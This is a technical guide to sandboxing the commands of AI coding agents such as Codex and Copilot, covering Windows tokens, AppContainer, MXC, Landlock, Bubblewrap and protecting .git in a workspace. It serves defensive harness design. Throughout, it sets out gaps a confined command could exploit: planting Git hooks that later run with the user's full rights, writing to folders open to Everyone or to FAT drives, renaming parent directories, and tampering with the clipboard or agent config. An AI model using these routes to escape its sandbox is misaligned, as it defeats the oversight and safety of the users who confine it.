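Removing Everyone's permission can break a program that relies on it. Adding a deny entry for `sandbox-write` to the folder's ACL is less disruptive, because it makes the second check fail without affecting other programs. Either change requires the right to edit that ACL, so Ana may need an administrator.

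Taking Everyone off the restricting list would protect these folders too. But the commands would then lose write access to every object they can change only through an entry for Everyone, including objects that Windows programs share. OpenAI kept Everyone on the list, as Microsoft does for its services.

### Which rights count as writing

Microsoft's reference for `CreateRestrictedToken` says that the restricting SIDs count "only when evaluating write access", but doesn't list which rights count as write access. The obvious candidate is the generic write right, which Windows translates into specific rights for each type of object. For a file, these include writing data, appending data, and changing attributes and extended attributes. Deleting the file, changing its ACL and changing its owner require the separate rights DELETE, WRITE_DAC and WRITE_OWNER. If the second check skipped those three,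 a command could delete Ana's contracts, or give `sandbox-write` permission to edit them.

Other evidence suggests that the second check does apply to deletion. OpenAI gave its synthetic SID delete access to the workspace as well as write access, and the delete access would have been unnecessary if the check didn't cover deletion. OpenAI also warns that the sandbox can't prevent deletions where Everyone may write, which implies that it prevents them elsewhere.

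It is harder to judge whether the second check blocks changes to the ACL, because an object's owner has a special right to make them. In the pseudocode of *Access Checks, part 2*, Windows grants this right before it runs either check. Taken literally, that would let a sandboxed command rewrite the ACL of anything Ana owns, including her documents. But the pseudocode is rough, according to the post, and the experiment on service accounts suggests otherwise. Its author attributes much of the write access under ordinary tokens to the owner's right, since the accounts owned the files and keys. With write-restricted tokens, none of those files or keys were writable, so the second check seems to apply to the owner's right as well.

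Microsoft's documentation contains no comparable evidence about changes of ownership. Removing the take-ownership privilege blocks the known way around the ACL, but a harness developer should test whether a command can change the owner of a disposable "canary" file placed outside the workspace.

| Operation | Right it needs | Does the second check apply? |
|---|---|---|
| overwrite, append, truncate | write or append data | yes, by the definition of the flag |
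| create a file or directory | add an entry to the parent directory | yes, for the same reason |
| change timestamps or attributes | write attributes | yes, if "write access" means generic write |
| delete or rename | DELETE on the file, or the right to delete entries in its directory | yes, judging by OpenAI's design |
| change the ACL | WRITE_DAC | probably, judging by the experiment |
| change the owner | WRITE_OWNER | needs a test |

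If the second check covers WRITE_DAC, the harness should also withhold that right inside the workspace. An entry that gives `sandbox-write` full control of `shop` would include WRITE_DAC, and a command could then remove any deny entry that protects `shop\.git`. Write, execute and delete rights are enough for ordinary work.

The restriction covers every object with an ACL, not just files. Inside the sandbox, a program will usually fail to save its settings in the registry, Windows' central settings database. A command also can't write to the memory of Ana's text editor unless the editor's ACL allows it. But the check can't protect objects that have no ACL. According to Chromium's sandbox documentation, these include drives formatted with FAT or FAT32, which many USB sticks use. If Ana keeps her backups on such a stick, an agent's command can delete them while the stick is plugged in.

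### OpenAI's first design

OpenAI's first working sandbox for Windows followed the pattern in Ana's example. Wiesen calls it the unelevated sandbox because neither its setup nor its commands require administrator rights. If Ana uses it in `shop`, it works like this:

1. Codex creates the synthetic SID `sandbox-write`.
2. It gives that SID write, execute and delete access to `shop` and to any further writable roots in Ana's settings.
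3. It denies the same SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` in `shop`.
4. For each command, it creates a write-restricted token with Everyone, the login session and `sandbox-write` as restricting SIDs, and starts the command with that token.

*Windows Sandbox Security Details* (2025), a document from the Codex source code, says that commands in workspace-write mode can also write to the user's temporary directory.

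OpenAI also considered Windows integrity levels, which rank processes and objects by trust. A process with a low level can't write to an object with a higher one. Codex could have run its commands at the low level and marked `shop` as low too, but this check would then no longer stop other low-integrity processes from writing to `shop`, such as a browser component that an attacker has taken over. The synthetic SID gives access only to Codex's commands.

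Most of the design's drawbacks come from storing the policy on disk. Windows copies an inheritable entry to every existing file and directory below the one that receives it, so setup is slow in a JavaScript project like `shop`, which has tens of thousands of package files. Changing the writable roots means editing ACLs again, whereas on macOS Codex can write a new profile for the next command. However, the harness can make a command read-only in `shop` without editing the ACLs, by leaving `sandbox-write` off that command's list.

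The entries also stay after the command has ended. Wiesen considers this a small intrusion because only the sandbox uses the SID. The entries don't affect other programs, but they can affect later sandboxed commands. If Ana used Codex in `shop-old` last year and Codex uses the same SID for every workspace, the old entry lets an agent working in `shop` today change `shop-old` too. Wiesen describes a setup that creates the SID only if it doesn't exist yet, which suggests that at least some versions reused it. A harness can avoid the problem by creating a separate SID for each workspace or by removing the old entries before starting work elsewhere.

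A file can also keep its permissions when it is moved. When Ana uses the `move` command to put a finished contract from `shop` into `Documents` on the same disk, Windows normally keeps the file's ACL, including the entry for `sandbox-write`, so the agent's commands can still edit the contract. A copy would be safe because it inherits the entries of `Documents`.

Hard links cause a similar problem because all names of an NTFS file share one ACL. If pnpm has linked a package file into both `shop` and `shop-old`, the entry that Codex adds in `shop` also makes the file writable under its name in `shop-old`. Landlock would at least refuse a write through the `shop-old` name. The setup program should therefore look for files with several names before it changes any ACLs.

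OpenAI replaced the design because of its weak control over network access, not because of these drawbacks. Stronger control needed firewall rules, which in turn needed separate accounts for the commands. The newer version, which InfoQ (2026) covered in June, still runs each command with a write-restricted token and the same kinds of restricting SIDs, so folders that are open to Everyone remain writable. According to OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026, users can choose either version.

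### Chromium's older and stricter sandbox

Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, used restricted tokens long before coding agents did. Chromium Blog (2008) describes the token for the renderer, the process that handles web pages. The token's restricting list holds a single SID, that of a null user with no permissions on any object. The second check therefore fails for practically everything, and because it isn't limited to writes, the renderer can't open files for reading either.

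According to Chromium's current documentation, the token also has no privileges, and all of its ordinary SIDs except the login session's are deny-only. The browser opens whatever the renderer needs and passes it the handles. This works because Chromium's developers wrote both programs. A compiler or test runner opens its own files, so an agent harness has to let it read the disk and write to the workspace directly.

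The Microsoft engineer who wrote about practical sandboxing doubted that restricted tokens could contain such general-purpose programs. Windows 2000 had included such an attempt, SAFER, which the engineer considers a failure because the restricted programs shared a desktop with all the others. On Windows, a desktop is an object that holds a set of windows, and programs on the same desktop can send one another messages without an ACL check. A restricted program could use such messages to make Ana's text editor do something the restricted program is not allowed to do. In the engineer's view, a sandbox that allows this may slow malicious software but cannot be relied on to stop it.

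Chromium deals with the problem by giving its restricted processes their own invisible desktop. Codex also uses a private desktop by default, though users can turn it off if a program doesn't work with it. A separate desktop does not isolate the clipboard, which several desktops can share. Chromium blocks clipboard access with a job object, a Windows mechanism that places common limits on a group of processes. Without a similar limit, a confined command could replace text Ana has copied, and she might paste the replacement into an unrestricted terminal.

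## Separate accounts, AppContainer and execution containers in Windows

The write-restricted token limited where Codex's commands could write, but OpenAI also wanted to cut them off from the network. Windows Firewall can block outgoing traffic, but Wiesen could not find a rule that would apply only to the sandboxed commands.

A firewall rule can apply to a user account, but the commands ran under Ana's account, so the rule would have blocked her browser too. A rule can also apply to a program, but one for `python.exe` would block the scripts Ana runs herself, and one for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover the Git and Python processes that Codex starts. Rules for ports or addresses don't distinguish between processes. Only the sandboxed processes had `sandbox-write` among their restricting SIDs, but Windows Firewall can't match restricting SIDs. OpenAI therefore ran the commands under separate accounts,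 which also changed how Windows checks their access to files.

### Two accounts and a command runner

Wiesen calls the new design the elevated sandbox because its setup needs administrator rights. A separate program, `codex-windows-sandbox-setup.exe`, handles the setup so that the harness can keep running with Ana's ordinary rights. It creates the synthetic SID and two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and adds firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic from the offline account. Commands that are allowed to use the network run under the online account.

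The setup program also encrypts both accounts' passwords and stores them where neither account can read them. This helps confine writes as well as network access, because a command that learned a password could try to start a new process without the restricted token.

Starting a command under another account took more work than OpenAI expected. At first, `codex.exe` was to log in to the sandbox account, make a restricted copy of that account's token and start the command with it. Windows refused the last step. An ordinary program may start a process with a restricted copy of its own token, but this token belonged to someone else. OpenAI solved the problem with another program, the command runner:

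1. `codex.exe`, running as Ana, starts `codex-command-runner.exe` under one of the sandbox accounts.
2. The runner makes a write-restricted copy of its own token. The restricting SIDs are Everyone, the runner's login session and `sandbox-write`.
3. The runner starts the model's command with that copy.

The runner has no restricted token, but it doesn't interpret the model's text. The restriction is in place before a shell interprets that text.

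### What the new accounts change for files

Windows still applies both checks to every write, but the ordinary check now uses the sandbox account's SIDs instead of Ana's. A command can write in `shop` only if the ACL grants write access to both the sandbox account and `sandbox-write`. If `shop` is in Ana's user directory, where other ordinary accounts normally have no rights, the harness has to add entries for both.

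Both checks now block writes to `Documents`. The separate account also removes most of the doubt about whether a command could change a document's ACL. Windows lets a file's owner change its ACL, and in the earlier design the commands ran as the owner of Ana's documents. The sandbox account owns only the files that its commands create, which are mainly in `shop`.

The gaps in the earlier design remain. Commands can still write to folders open to Everyone, such as `C:\Exchange`, to drives without ACLs, and to files that kept their old ACL entries when Ana moved them out of `shop`.

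Windows accounts can't normally read one another's user directories, so the setup program gives the sandbox accounts read access to Ana's user directory, `C:\Windows`, `C:\Program Files` and a few other places. The list is best-effort. Changing so many ACLs is slow, so the work continues in the background after Codex is ready to use, and a command that runs early may fail to read a file that it could read a few minutes later.

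Some tools also behave differently under another account. Git refuses by default to work in a repository that belongs to another user, so the harness has to configure it to trust `shop`. Programs that keep settings in the current user's part of the registry read the sandbox account's settings instead of Ana's.

### Integrity levels

Before building its own sandbox, OpenAI considered three mechanisms that Windows already had: integrity levels, AppContainer and the Windows Sandbox virtual machine.

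A process can't write to an object with a higher integrity level than its own, even if the object's ACL allows it. Ordinary programs run at the medium level, and files without a label count as medium.

To apply Ana's policy, the harness would label `shop` and a temporary directory as low and run the agent's commands at the low level. The commands could then write in both places, but not in `Documents` or in `C:\Exchange`, where the medium level overrides the entry for Everyone. They could still read whatever Ana can. The setup wouldn't require administrator rights.

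But the label would also give write access to every other low-integrity process. A hijacked browser component, for example, could then edit Ana's test script. The next time she ran the tests herself, at medium integrity, the altered script would run with all her rights. Wiesen considered this much riskier than adding ACL entries for a SID that only the sandbox uses.

### AppContainer

AppContainer is Windows' built-in sandbox for apps. A process in an AppContainer has a *package SID*, which identifies the container, and may have capability SIDs, which stand for kinds of access such as using the internet. The process can open a file only if the file's permissions grant access to both the user's ordinary SIDs and the container's SIDs. This resembles the double check on a restricted token, but it covers reading as well as writing, and an entry for Everyone doesn't satisfy the check on the container's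 SIDs.

For Ana, the harness would give the package SID write access to `shop`. The commands couldn't write to `Documents` or `C:\Exchange`, and other low-integrity programs wouldn't gain access to `shop`.

But her tests might not run. AppContainers can normally read Windows' own directories and `C:\Program Files`, so a copy of Node.js installed there would start. A Python installation in her user directory would fail to start, as would a build tool that needs a library from another project. Wiesen concluded that AppContainer suits apps whose needs are known in advance, whereas Codex runs shells, package managers and any other program the agent picks. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the same reason for allowing broad read access on every system, noting that compilers and build tools depend on files outside the repository.

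The table compares the mechanisms, assuming the harness has added the necessary entries and labels for `shop`.

| Request | Restricted token, Ana's account | Restricted token, separate account | Low integrity | AppContainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a command writes in `shop` | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| a command writes in `Documents` | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| a command writes in `C:\Exchange` | **allowed** | **allowed** | refused | refused |
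| a command reads `Documents` | allowed | allowed once setup has granted it | allowed | refused unless granted |
| an unrelated low-integrity program writes in `shop` | refused | refused | **allowed** | refused |

### Microsoft's execution containers

Microsoft has since built an agent sandbox on AppContainer. Microsoft announced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) on 2 June 2026 in *Windows platform security for AI agents*. MXC is an open-source library that a harness can use instead of programming each system's sandbox itself. The harness passes MXC a command and a policy, and MXC translates the policy for one of several *backends*, which enforce it.

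In the format of June 2026, Ana's policy on Windows would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\Program Files\\nodejs"],
    "readwritePaths": [
      "C:\\Users\\ana\\shop",
      "C:\\Users\\ana\\AppData\\Local\\Temp"
    ]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false }
}
```

The list of read-only paths is needed because AppContainer restricts reading. MXC has a helper function that produces such a list from the process's environment, so Ana doesn't have to find every tool by hand. The function can't detect in advance a file that a build script tries to read halfway through.

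The same kind of policy leads to quite different operations on each system:

| System | Default backend | What a read-write path becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | process container, based on AppContainer | a path that Windows opens to the container, or an ACL entry for its package SID |
| Linux | Bubblewrap | a writable mount in the command's view of the disk |
| macOS | Seatbelt | permission to write below that path in a Seatbelt profile |

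Ana would still have to change the paths for each system, and the results wouldn't be identical. On Linux, Bubblewrap can hide `Documents` from the command entirely, so a program that looks for it gets a "not found" error instead of being denied access. A policy is also limited to what its backend can enforce. According to dsebastien's note *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, the macOS backend rejects network rules for particular hosts because Seatbelt can't enforce them.

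Even on Windows, the mechanism depends on the machine. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, traces how the June code chose between three methods:

- If Windows has a new function for creating sandboxed processes, MXC passes it the whole policy, including the lists of paths, and Windows sets up the AppContainer and the file access.
- Otherwise, MXC can register the permitted paths with a Windows service that handles file access for AppContainers. The standard build of June left this method out.
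- As a last resort, MXC edits the ACLs of the files themselves, as Codex does, and adds entries for the package SID.

MXC removes the ACL entries when the command ends. It also keeps a record of them on disk so it can remove them at the next start if the harness crashes. Codex's design leaves its entries in place, which is simpler but can give a later agent access to an old workspace.

MXC applies further limits before the command runs. It creates the process in a suspended state and attaches a job object that can block the clipboard and simulated keystrokes. If the policy forbids a graphical interface, MXC also disables the system calls for windows and graphics, which closes off a large part of the kernel to attackers.

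AppContainer also offers a way around the firewall problem that led OpenAI to create separate accounts, because Windows Firewall rules can target a package SID but not a restricting SID. MXC doesn't need a rule to block internet access completely, because a process in an AppContainer has no internet access unless it holds the capability for it.

### Other containers in MXC

MXC has other backends for people who want more separation. One of them, *session isolation*, resembles OpenAI's separate accounts, except that Windows creates the account and also gives the agent its own desktop and clipboard. The harness has to share each folder with that account explicitly. According to Holmwood, the June code discarded requests to share whole drives or system directories, because sharing one would also share everything below it. The filter compares paths as text, so it can miss alternative spellings.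 According to a comment in the code, the filter is an emergency measure and the proper fix belongs in Windows.

Another MXC backend runs commands in Windows Sandbox, the disposable virtual machine that Wiesen had rejected for Codex. A background program manages the virtual machine, an agent program inside it runs the commands, and four network connections carry the control messages and the input and output. Wiesen wanted to avoid this sort of bridging. Windows Home also lacks Windows Sandbox, so many Codex users couldn't have used it.

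### From preview to version 1.0

Microsoft warned in the README for the June version of MXC that some generated policies were too permissive and that users should not treat any MXC profile as a security boundary.

The README also listed denied paths as unsupported on Windows. A denied path is an exception to a broader permission, so Ana would have had no obvious way to protect `shop\.git` while allowing writes to the rest of `shop`. When MXC enforces a policy through ACLs, a read-only entry for `.git` doesn't help, because it doesn't cancel the write permission that `.git` inherits from `shop`.

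demondelap1ace (2026) found in *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* that the Windows code returned an error if a policy contained denied paths, except in the mode that edits ACLs. If the code had silently ignored those paths, Ana would have believed that `.git` was safe.

MXC was still in early preview on 7 July, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Microsoft released version 1.0.0 on 7 October with editions for Rust, C# (through .NET) and Node.js, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). Only the Node.js edition had existed in June. Microsoft also promised to keep the interface compatible throughout the 1.x versions, and it released a patch on 17 October, according to dsebastien.

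For write confinement, the more important change is that MXC now enforces denied paths on Windows. dsebastien, citing the October documentation, writes that Windows does this itself on machines with the new function, and that on other machines MXC adds temporary deny entries to the files' ACLs. This won't suit `.git` if the deny entry blocks reading as well as writing, because even `git status` will then fail.

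Microsoft removed the README's warning on 6 October, the day before the release. dsebastien points out that no backend changed at the same time, and still regards MXC as protection against accidents but not against a determined attacker. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* confirms that the process container on Windows still relies on AppContainer.

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, uses MXC for its local sandbox. GitHub opened a public preview on 2 June (GitHub, 2026) and made the sandbox generally available on 7 October. Companies can require the sandbox and set limits that developers can't weaken. Where supported, it can also cover local MCP servers, whereas Codex leaves those servers to enforce their own limits. Users turn the sandbox on in a Copilot command-line session with `/sandbox enable`, according to GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes*.

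It is less clear whether Codex uses MXC. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that Codex supports MXC, but dsebastien could not confirm from the code or documentation that Codex uses it on Windows. In Microsoft's June announcement, Wiesen spoke only of exploring new patterns with MXC. These sources do not show that OpenAI has replaced its own sandbox.

### Choosing between the two approaches

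Ordinary development tools run more easily in OpenAI's sandbox because, once setup has finished, a compiler can read its libraries almost wherever they are, and only its writes are restricted. More builds will fail in an MXC process container until somebody adds the missing paths to the policy, although MXC can record the accesses a program needs. The container's narrower read access is an advantage if Ana doesn't want the agent to read her tax returns, but her policy allows reads, so for her it is mostly extra work.

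MXC has an advantage over Codex's sandbox for users without administrator rights. Codex's elevated sandbox needs those rights once, which may rule it out on a company laptop, and the alternative without them has only weak control over the network. An ordinary user can create an AppContainer and change the ACLs of her own files, but she would still need an administrator to give the AppContainer access to a system directory that AppContainers can't already use.

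MXC has a stricter Windows version requirement, since its process container needs Windows 11 24H2 or later. The June README doesn't limit it to particular editions, but SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* lists only Enterprise and Pro. That list is weak evidence, because the article also describes MXC as a layer backed by a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), which is wrong for the default backend. A harness should call MXC's function for checking whether the current machine is supported, and refuse to run the command if it isn't.

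In theory, AppContainer restricts writes more strongly than OpenAI's design because it blocks writes to folders open to the Everyone group, which are the largest known gap in that design. But both sandboxes depend on the same Windows kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat either. For riskier code, Microsoft offers a small virtual machine with its own kernel, though this option is still experimental in MXC.

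There is also little evidence that MXC works as designed. Holmwood documents how the June version builds its isolation, but not whether that isolation holds. In an October Hacker News discussion summarised by dsebastien, one commenter had almost no confidence in the code and another claimed to have escaped the sandbox but gave no proof. Until there are better tests, a developer who adopts MXC should check `Documents`, `C:\Exchange` and `shop\.git` on each version of Windows that the product supports, because MXC may enforce the same policy differently on each.

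## Keeping parts of a writable workspace read-only

Ana's policy lets commands change everything in `shop` except `shop/.git`. The exception is necessary because programs outside the sandbox also read and run files from the workspace.

### How a permitted write takes effect outside the sandbox

Git can run small programs called hooks at certain moments, for example just before a commit. It normally looks for them in `shop/.git/hooks`. If a sandboxed command could add a hook there, Git would run it with all of Ana's rights the next time she made a commit from her own terminal, and the hook could change `Documents`. The sandbox wouldn't prevent this, because the command itself would have written only inside `shop`, and Ana's Git isn't part of the sandboxed process tree.

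Several kinds of workspace file can have this effect:

| Kind of file | Examples | Program that uses it later |
|---|---|---|
| version-control data | `.git/hooks`; `.git/config`, which can name programs for Git to run | Git, when Ana uses it |
| editor settings | `.vscode/tasks.json`, `.devcontainer` | Ana's editor |
| agent configuration | `.codex`, `.agents` | the agent harness, in its next session |
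| the project's own code | tests, build scripts, `package.json` | Ana's terminal, when she runs the tests herself |

A sandbox can't make the last kind read-only, because Ana started the agent to edit those files. But she can see the edits with `git diff`, which shows changes to the source files that Git tracks but not changes inside `.git`. It therefore makes sense to protect files that the agent rarely needs to change and to review the rest before running them. Ana can also run her own tests in a sandbox. navikt's *cplt*, which sandboxes GitHub Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI and other agents, provides the `cplt exec` command for this.

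### Subtracting a directory in Seatbelt and Windows

The policy is a set difference, the writable roots minus the protected paths:

W = R \ P.

On macOS, a harness can express the subtraction with two rules:

```
(allow file-write* (subpath (param "WORKSPACE")))
(deny file-write*
    (literal (param "GIT_DIR"))
    (subpath (param "GIT_DIR")))
```

The `deny` has to come second because the last matching rule wins. In the opposite order, `.git` would be writable.

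An exception inside an `allow` rule, as in Codex's profile, limits only that rule. If Ana also made her whole home directory a writable root, the rule for that root would cover `shop/.git` too and would need the same exception. A `deny` at the end of the profile overrides every earlier `allow`.

On Windows, the harness adds an entry to the ACL of `.git` that denies write access to the synthetic SID `sandbox-write`. Here the `deny` has to come first, because Windows reads the entries in order and stops once it has granted every requested right or found a denial. The relevant entries on `.git` would be these:

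1. deny `sandbox-write` writing and deleting (set on `.git` itself)
2. allow `sandbox-write` writing, executing and deleting (inherited from `shop`)
3. allow Ana full control (inherited)

In the standard order, entries set on the object itself precede inherited ones, and within each group the denials come first. For `.git/config`, entries inherited from `.git` precede those from `shop`, so the denial applies. The denial can fail for a file inside `.git` that has its own entry allowing `sandbox-write`, perhaps because Ana moved the file there. Some Windows functions also store entries in whatever order the caller supplies, so the setup program should check the resulting ACLs.

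Windows lets a process delete or rename `.git` if it has either the right to delete that directory or the right to delete entries in `shop`. The denial on `.git` therefore doesn't prevent deletion if `sandbox-write` has the second right on `shop`. The harness should withhold that second right and let files inherit the ordinary delete right instead.

The denial leaves reading alone, since a write-restricted token's second check applies only to writes. `git status` and `git log` still work.

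### Why Landlock can't subtract

Under Landlock's layer formula, a layer permits a right on an object o if some rule grants the right on a directory in U(o), the set containing o and everything above it. Every directory at or above `shop` is also above `shop/.git`, so

U(`shop`) ⊆ U(`shop/.git`).

A Landlock rule that grants a right on `shop` also grants it on `shop/.git`. For a command to create files directly in `shop`, every layer must grant the creation right there, and so must also grant it in `shop/.git`. Landlock rules therefore can't allow new files in `shop` while forbidding them in `shop/.git`, even with more layers.

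Suess (2025), in *[PATCH 0/3] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, gives a simpler version of the same example. If one rule grants read and write access to `/a` and another grants only read access to `/a/b`, `/a/b` is still writable. A rule that grants no access doesn't help either. According to a comment in Suess's *[PATCH v9 2/9] landlock* (2026), Landlock would ignore such a rule when checking a path, so the kernel normally rejects it with an error.

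### Granting each child separately

The harness can avoid granting anything on `shop` itself. Suppose `shop` contains `src`, `tests`, `node_modules`, `package.json` and `.git`. The harness adds a rule for each of the first four and none for `.git`. The commands can then do the following:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| create `src/coupon.js` | allowed |
| move `src/cart.js` to `tests` | allowed |
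| overwrite `package.json` in place | allowed |
| write to `.git/config` | EACCES |
| create `package-lock.json` in `shop` | EACCES |
| save `package.json` by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one | EACCES |
| rename `src` to `source` | EACCES |

The protection works, but an agent could hardly work this way, because package managers, compilers and test runners all need to create files at the top of a project and would fail. The harness could create some of these files in advance, but it would have to guess their names. Asking Ana each time would mean constant requests for approval.

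Salaün recommends granting rights as far down the directory tree as possible. This suits a program that writes only to a log directory and a cache.

Suess has proposed a flag for Landlock rules, `LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT`, that would stop a directory from inheriting the rights granted to its parent directories. A rule with this flag could then grant only read access to `.git`. In *[PATCH v9 6/9] landlock* (2026), he planned the flag for ABI 11, but ABI 11 shipped with a different feature, and the October 2026 guide doesn't list the flag. A Linux harness therefore needs another mechanism for now.

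### Read-only bind mounts

A bind mount can be read-only even if the same directory is writable at its other path. Bubblewrap sets up such mounts in a new mount namespace, so Ana's Git, which runs outside that namespace, can still write to `.git`.

This command runs her tests with the policy for `shop`:

```
bwrap --unshare-user --unshare-pid \
      --ro-bind / / \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc \
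      --bind /tmp /tmp \
      --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git /home/ana/shop/.git \
      npm test
```

Bubblewrap carries out the mounts in the order given:

1. `--ro-bind / /` makes the whole disk visible but read-only.
2. `--dev` and `--proc` supply a small set of devices, including `/dev/null`, and fresh information about processes.
3. The two `--bind` options make `/tmp` and `shop` writable.
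4. The last option places a read-only mount of `.git` over the writable one.

If the last two mounts changed places, the writable mount of `shop` would cover the read-only one and `.git` would be writable.

When a test tries to write to `.git/config`, the write fails with EROFS, "read-only file system", because the path leads into the read-only mount. The same happens with `chmod` and the other attribute changes that Landlock can't restrict. Moving or hard-linking a file between `.git` and the rest of `shop` fails too, because Linux doesn't allow either across mounts. A command may create another user namespace and gain capabilities there, but the kernel locks the inherited mounts, so the command can't remove the read-only mount or make it writable.

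More complicated policies follow the same pattern. *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the README for Codex's Linux sandbox, gives an example where `/repo` is writable, `/repo/a` is closed and `/repo/a/b` is writable again. Codex applies the entries from broadest to most specific.

### What Bubblewrap requires of the host

An ordinary user can set up these mounts only inside a user namespace, which some systems restrict. According to navikt, Bubblewrap needs a workaround on Ubuntu 24.04 and later, where the security module AppArmor restricts user namespaces. The first version of the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL1) can't create the necessary namespaces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that Docker may also block the operations. The container then has to provide the isolation itself.

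Codex also needs Bubblewrap, which OpenAI tells Linux users to install with their package manager. Codex looks for `bwrap` in the shell's search path but skips any copy in the current working directory, so a repository can't supply a fake one there. If Codex finds none, it displays a warning and uses a copy built into its helper program.

Codex shows a warning at startup if Bubblewrap can't create user namespaces. On WSL1, Codex rejects any command that would need Bubblewrap.

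### Codex's move to Bubblewrap

Codex's Linux sandbox used to limit writes with Landlock, but it also needed mounts to protect `.git`. *linux sandbox*, an older README, describes how Codex created a user namespace and a mount namespace, mounted the protected paths read-only, and then applied its Landlock rules.

OpenAI added Bubblewrap behind a temporary setting on 4 February 2026, according to the commit message in *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026). OpenAI says Bubblewrap became the default in Codex 0.115. According to a comment in OpenAI's code, the new module matches the Seatbelt policy, which makes the disk read-only except for certain writable directories and keeps some paths inside those directories read-only.

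Users can still switch back to Landlock with the setting `features.use_legacy_landlock`. Codex applies this setting only to policies that the older format can express. It keeps using Bubblewrap for all other policies, because switching would lose the nested exceptions.

### Protected paths that don't exist yet

Suppose `shop` has no `.codex` directory. If a command creates one and puts settings in it, Codex may read them the next time Ana starts it. Making only existing directories read-only wouldn't prevent this.

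Seatbelt can easily protect a directory that doesn't exist yet, because its rules match paths. On macOS, Codex writes the rules for `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` even if the directories are missing. On Windows, a deny entry must be attached to an existing object, so a harness would have to create an empty directory first.

A bind mount also needs an existing path to cover. According to *codex-linux-sandbox*, when a protected path doesn't exist, Codex mounts `/dev/null` over its first missing part, which stops commands from creating anything there. Bubblewrap has to create an empty placeholder on the real disk for this mount. An empty `.git` can interfere with how Git locates the repository, so OpenAI later dropped this default protection for a missing `.git` or `.agents` on Linux and kept it for `.codex`.

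As a result, a command in a folder without a repository can create one with its own hooks. Codex will protect that `.git` during the next command, but by then the agent has already chosen its contents. Ana can avoid this by running `git init` before she starts the agent.

### Renamed directories

A command might also move the protected directory before it exits by renaming a directory above it. The next sandbox would then apply its policy to the old path. Suess (2026), in *[PATCH v8 00/10] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, calls this a sandbox-restart attack. His proposed flag would prevent it by blocking the renaming or removal of the protected directory and every directory above it.

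Seatbelt's rules depend on the path, so moving a parent directory could remove the protection while the command is still running. The profile should also deny deleting or renaming `shop` itself and any directory between `shop` and a protected path. `file-write-unlink` needs to be tested on each macOS version to see whether it covers every such rename.

With Bubblewrap, `shop` and `shop/.git` are both mount points, and the kernel prevents commands inside the sandbox from renaming a mount point. But if the protected path is deeper, such as `shop/packages/api/.codex`, a command can rename `packages`. The read-only mount moves with the directory, so `.codex` stays read-only until the sandbox ends. Before the next command, the harness should check that each protected path is still in place, and stop if one has moved.

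Programs outside the sandbox can also break this protection. If Ana's editor replaces a protected file while a command is running, the kernel removes the mount that covered the old file, and the new file is writable. Protecting whole directories and setting up new mounts for each command is safer.

### When `.git` is a file

Git lets Ana check out a second branch in a separate directory, called a worktree. In the worktree `shop-payment`, `.git` is a small text file with a line like this:

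```
gitdir: /home/ana/shop/.git/worktrees/shop-payment
```

OpenAI says that Codex protects both the file and the directory it names. If the file were writable, a command could point it at a directory with hooks and settings of its own. The named directory is usually outside the writable roots and so already read-only, but it may be inside one if Ana gives the agent several directories to work in.

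For a worktree, the directory named by the pointer holds the data specific to `shop-payment`, while the hooks and the main settings stay in `/home/ana/shop/.git`. A harness should protect that shared directory too, and can find it with `git rev-parse --git-common-dir`. It should run that command before the agent starts, while Ana's own files still determine the result.

Projects can also keep their hooks outside `.git` by setting Git's `core.hooksPath` to another directory, and some JavaScript projects use a tracked one such as `.husky`. Protecting `.git` alone leaves those hooks writable. navikt closes part of this gap by detecting a hooks directory in the user's global Git settings and blocking writes to it.

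### Letting the agent commit

A commit adds files to `.git`, so an agent under Ana's policy can't make one. She has three ways to allow it.

If Ana approves the harmless-looking command `git commit` outside the sandbox, Git runs the project's hooks with all her rights. A hook that runs the tests before each commit would then run code that the agent has just edited. Codex can send such requests to a reviewing model instead of Ana, but that model may also treat the command as an ordinary commit. A safer harness would turn off hooks for commits it runs outside the sandbox, for example with `git -c core.hooksPath=/dev/null commit`, and run the tests separately inside the sandbox.

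Another option is to protect only the dangerous parts of `.git`. navikt blocks writes to `.git/hooks`, `.git/config` and `.gitmodules`, the file that lists repositories nested inside the project. The agent can then commit within the sandbox, and any hooks that run are also confined. Its commits are unsigned by default because the sandbox also blocks access to Ana's private keys.

In Codex's newer policy format, a similar policy would look like this:

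```toml
[permissions.shop]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.shop.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".git" = "write"
".git/hooks" = "read"
".git/config" = "read"
```

This should work because specific entries override broader ones. OpenAI confirms such an override only for `.codex`, so Ana should test it for `.git`.

This option has three drawbacks. The agent can delete branches or rewrite the project's history, which is a serious loss if Ana has no other copy. The list of dangerous files must be complete, including the further hooks and settings that Git keeps inside `.git` for nested repositories. Some ordinary commands fail, such as creating a branch that follows one on a server, because Git records the connection in `.git/config`.

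The third option is for Ana to make the commits herself. This is probably best for her small project, since she should review the changes anyway.

### The lists in Codex and cplt

The lists below come from the documentation of spring 2026. Codex protects a few whole directories, while cplt picks out individual files.

| Path | Codex, workspace-write | cplt |
|---|---|---|
| `.git/hooks`, `.git/config` | read-only | writes blocked |
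| the rest of `.git` | read-only | not on the list of blocked paths |
| the directory that a `.git` file points to | read-only | not mentioned |
| `.gitmodules` | writable | writes blocked |
| `.codex`, `.agents` | read-only if they exist | not mentioned |
| `.vscode/tasks.json`, `.vscode/launch.json` | writable | writable, listed as a known risk |
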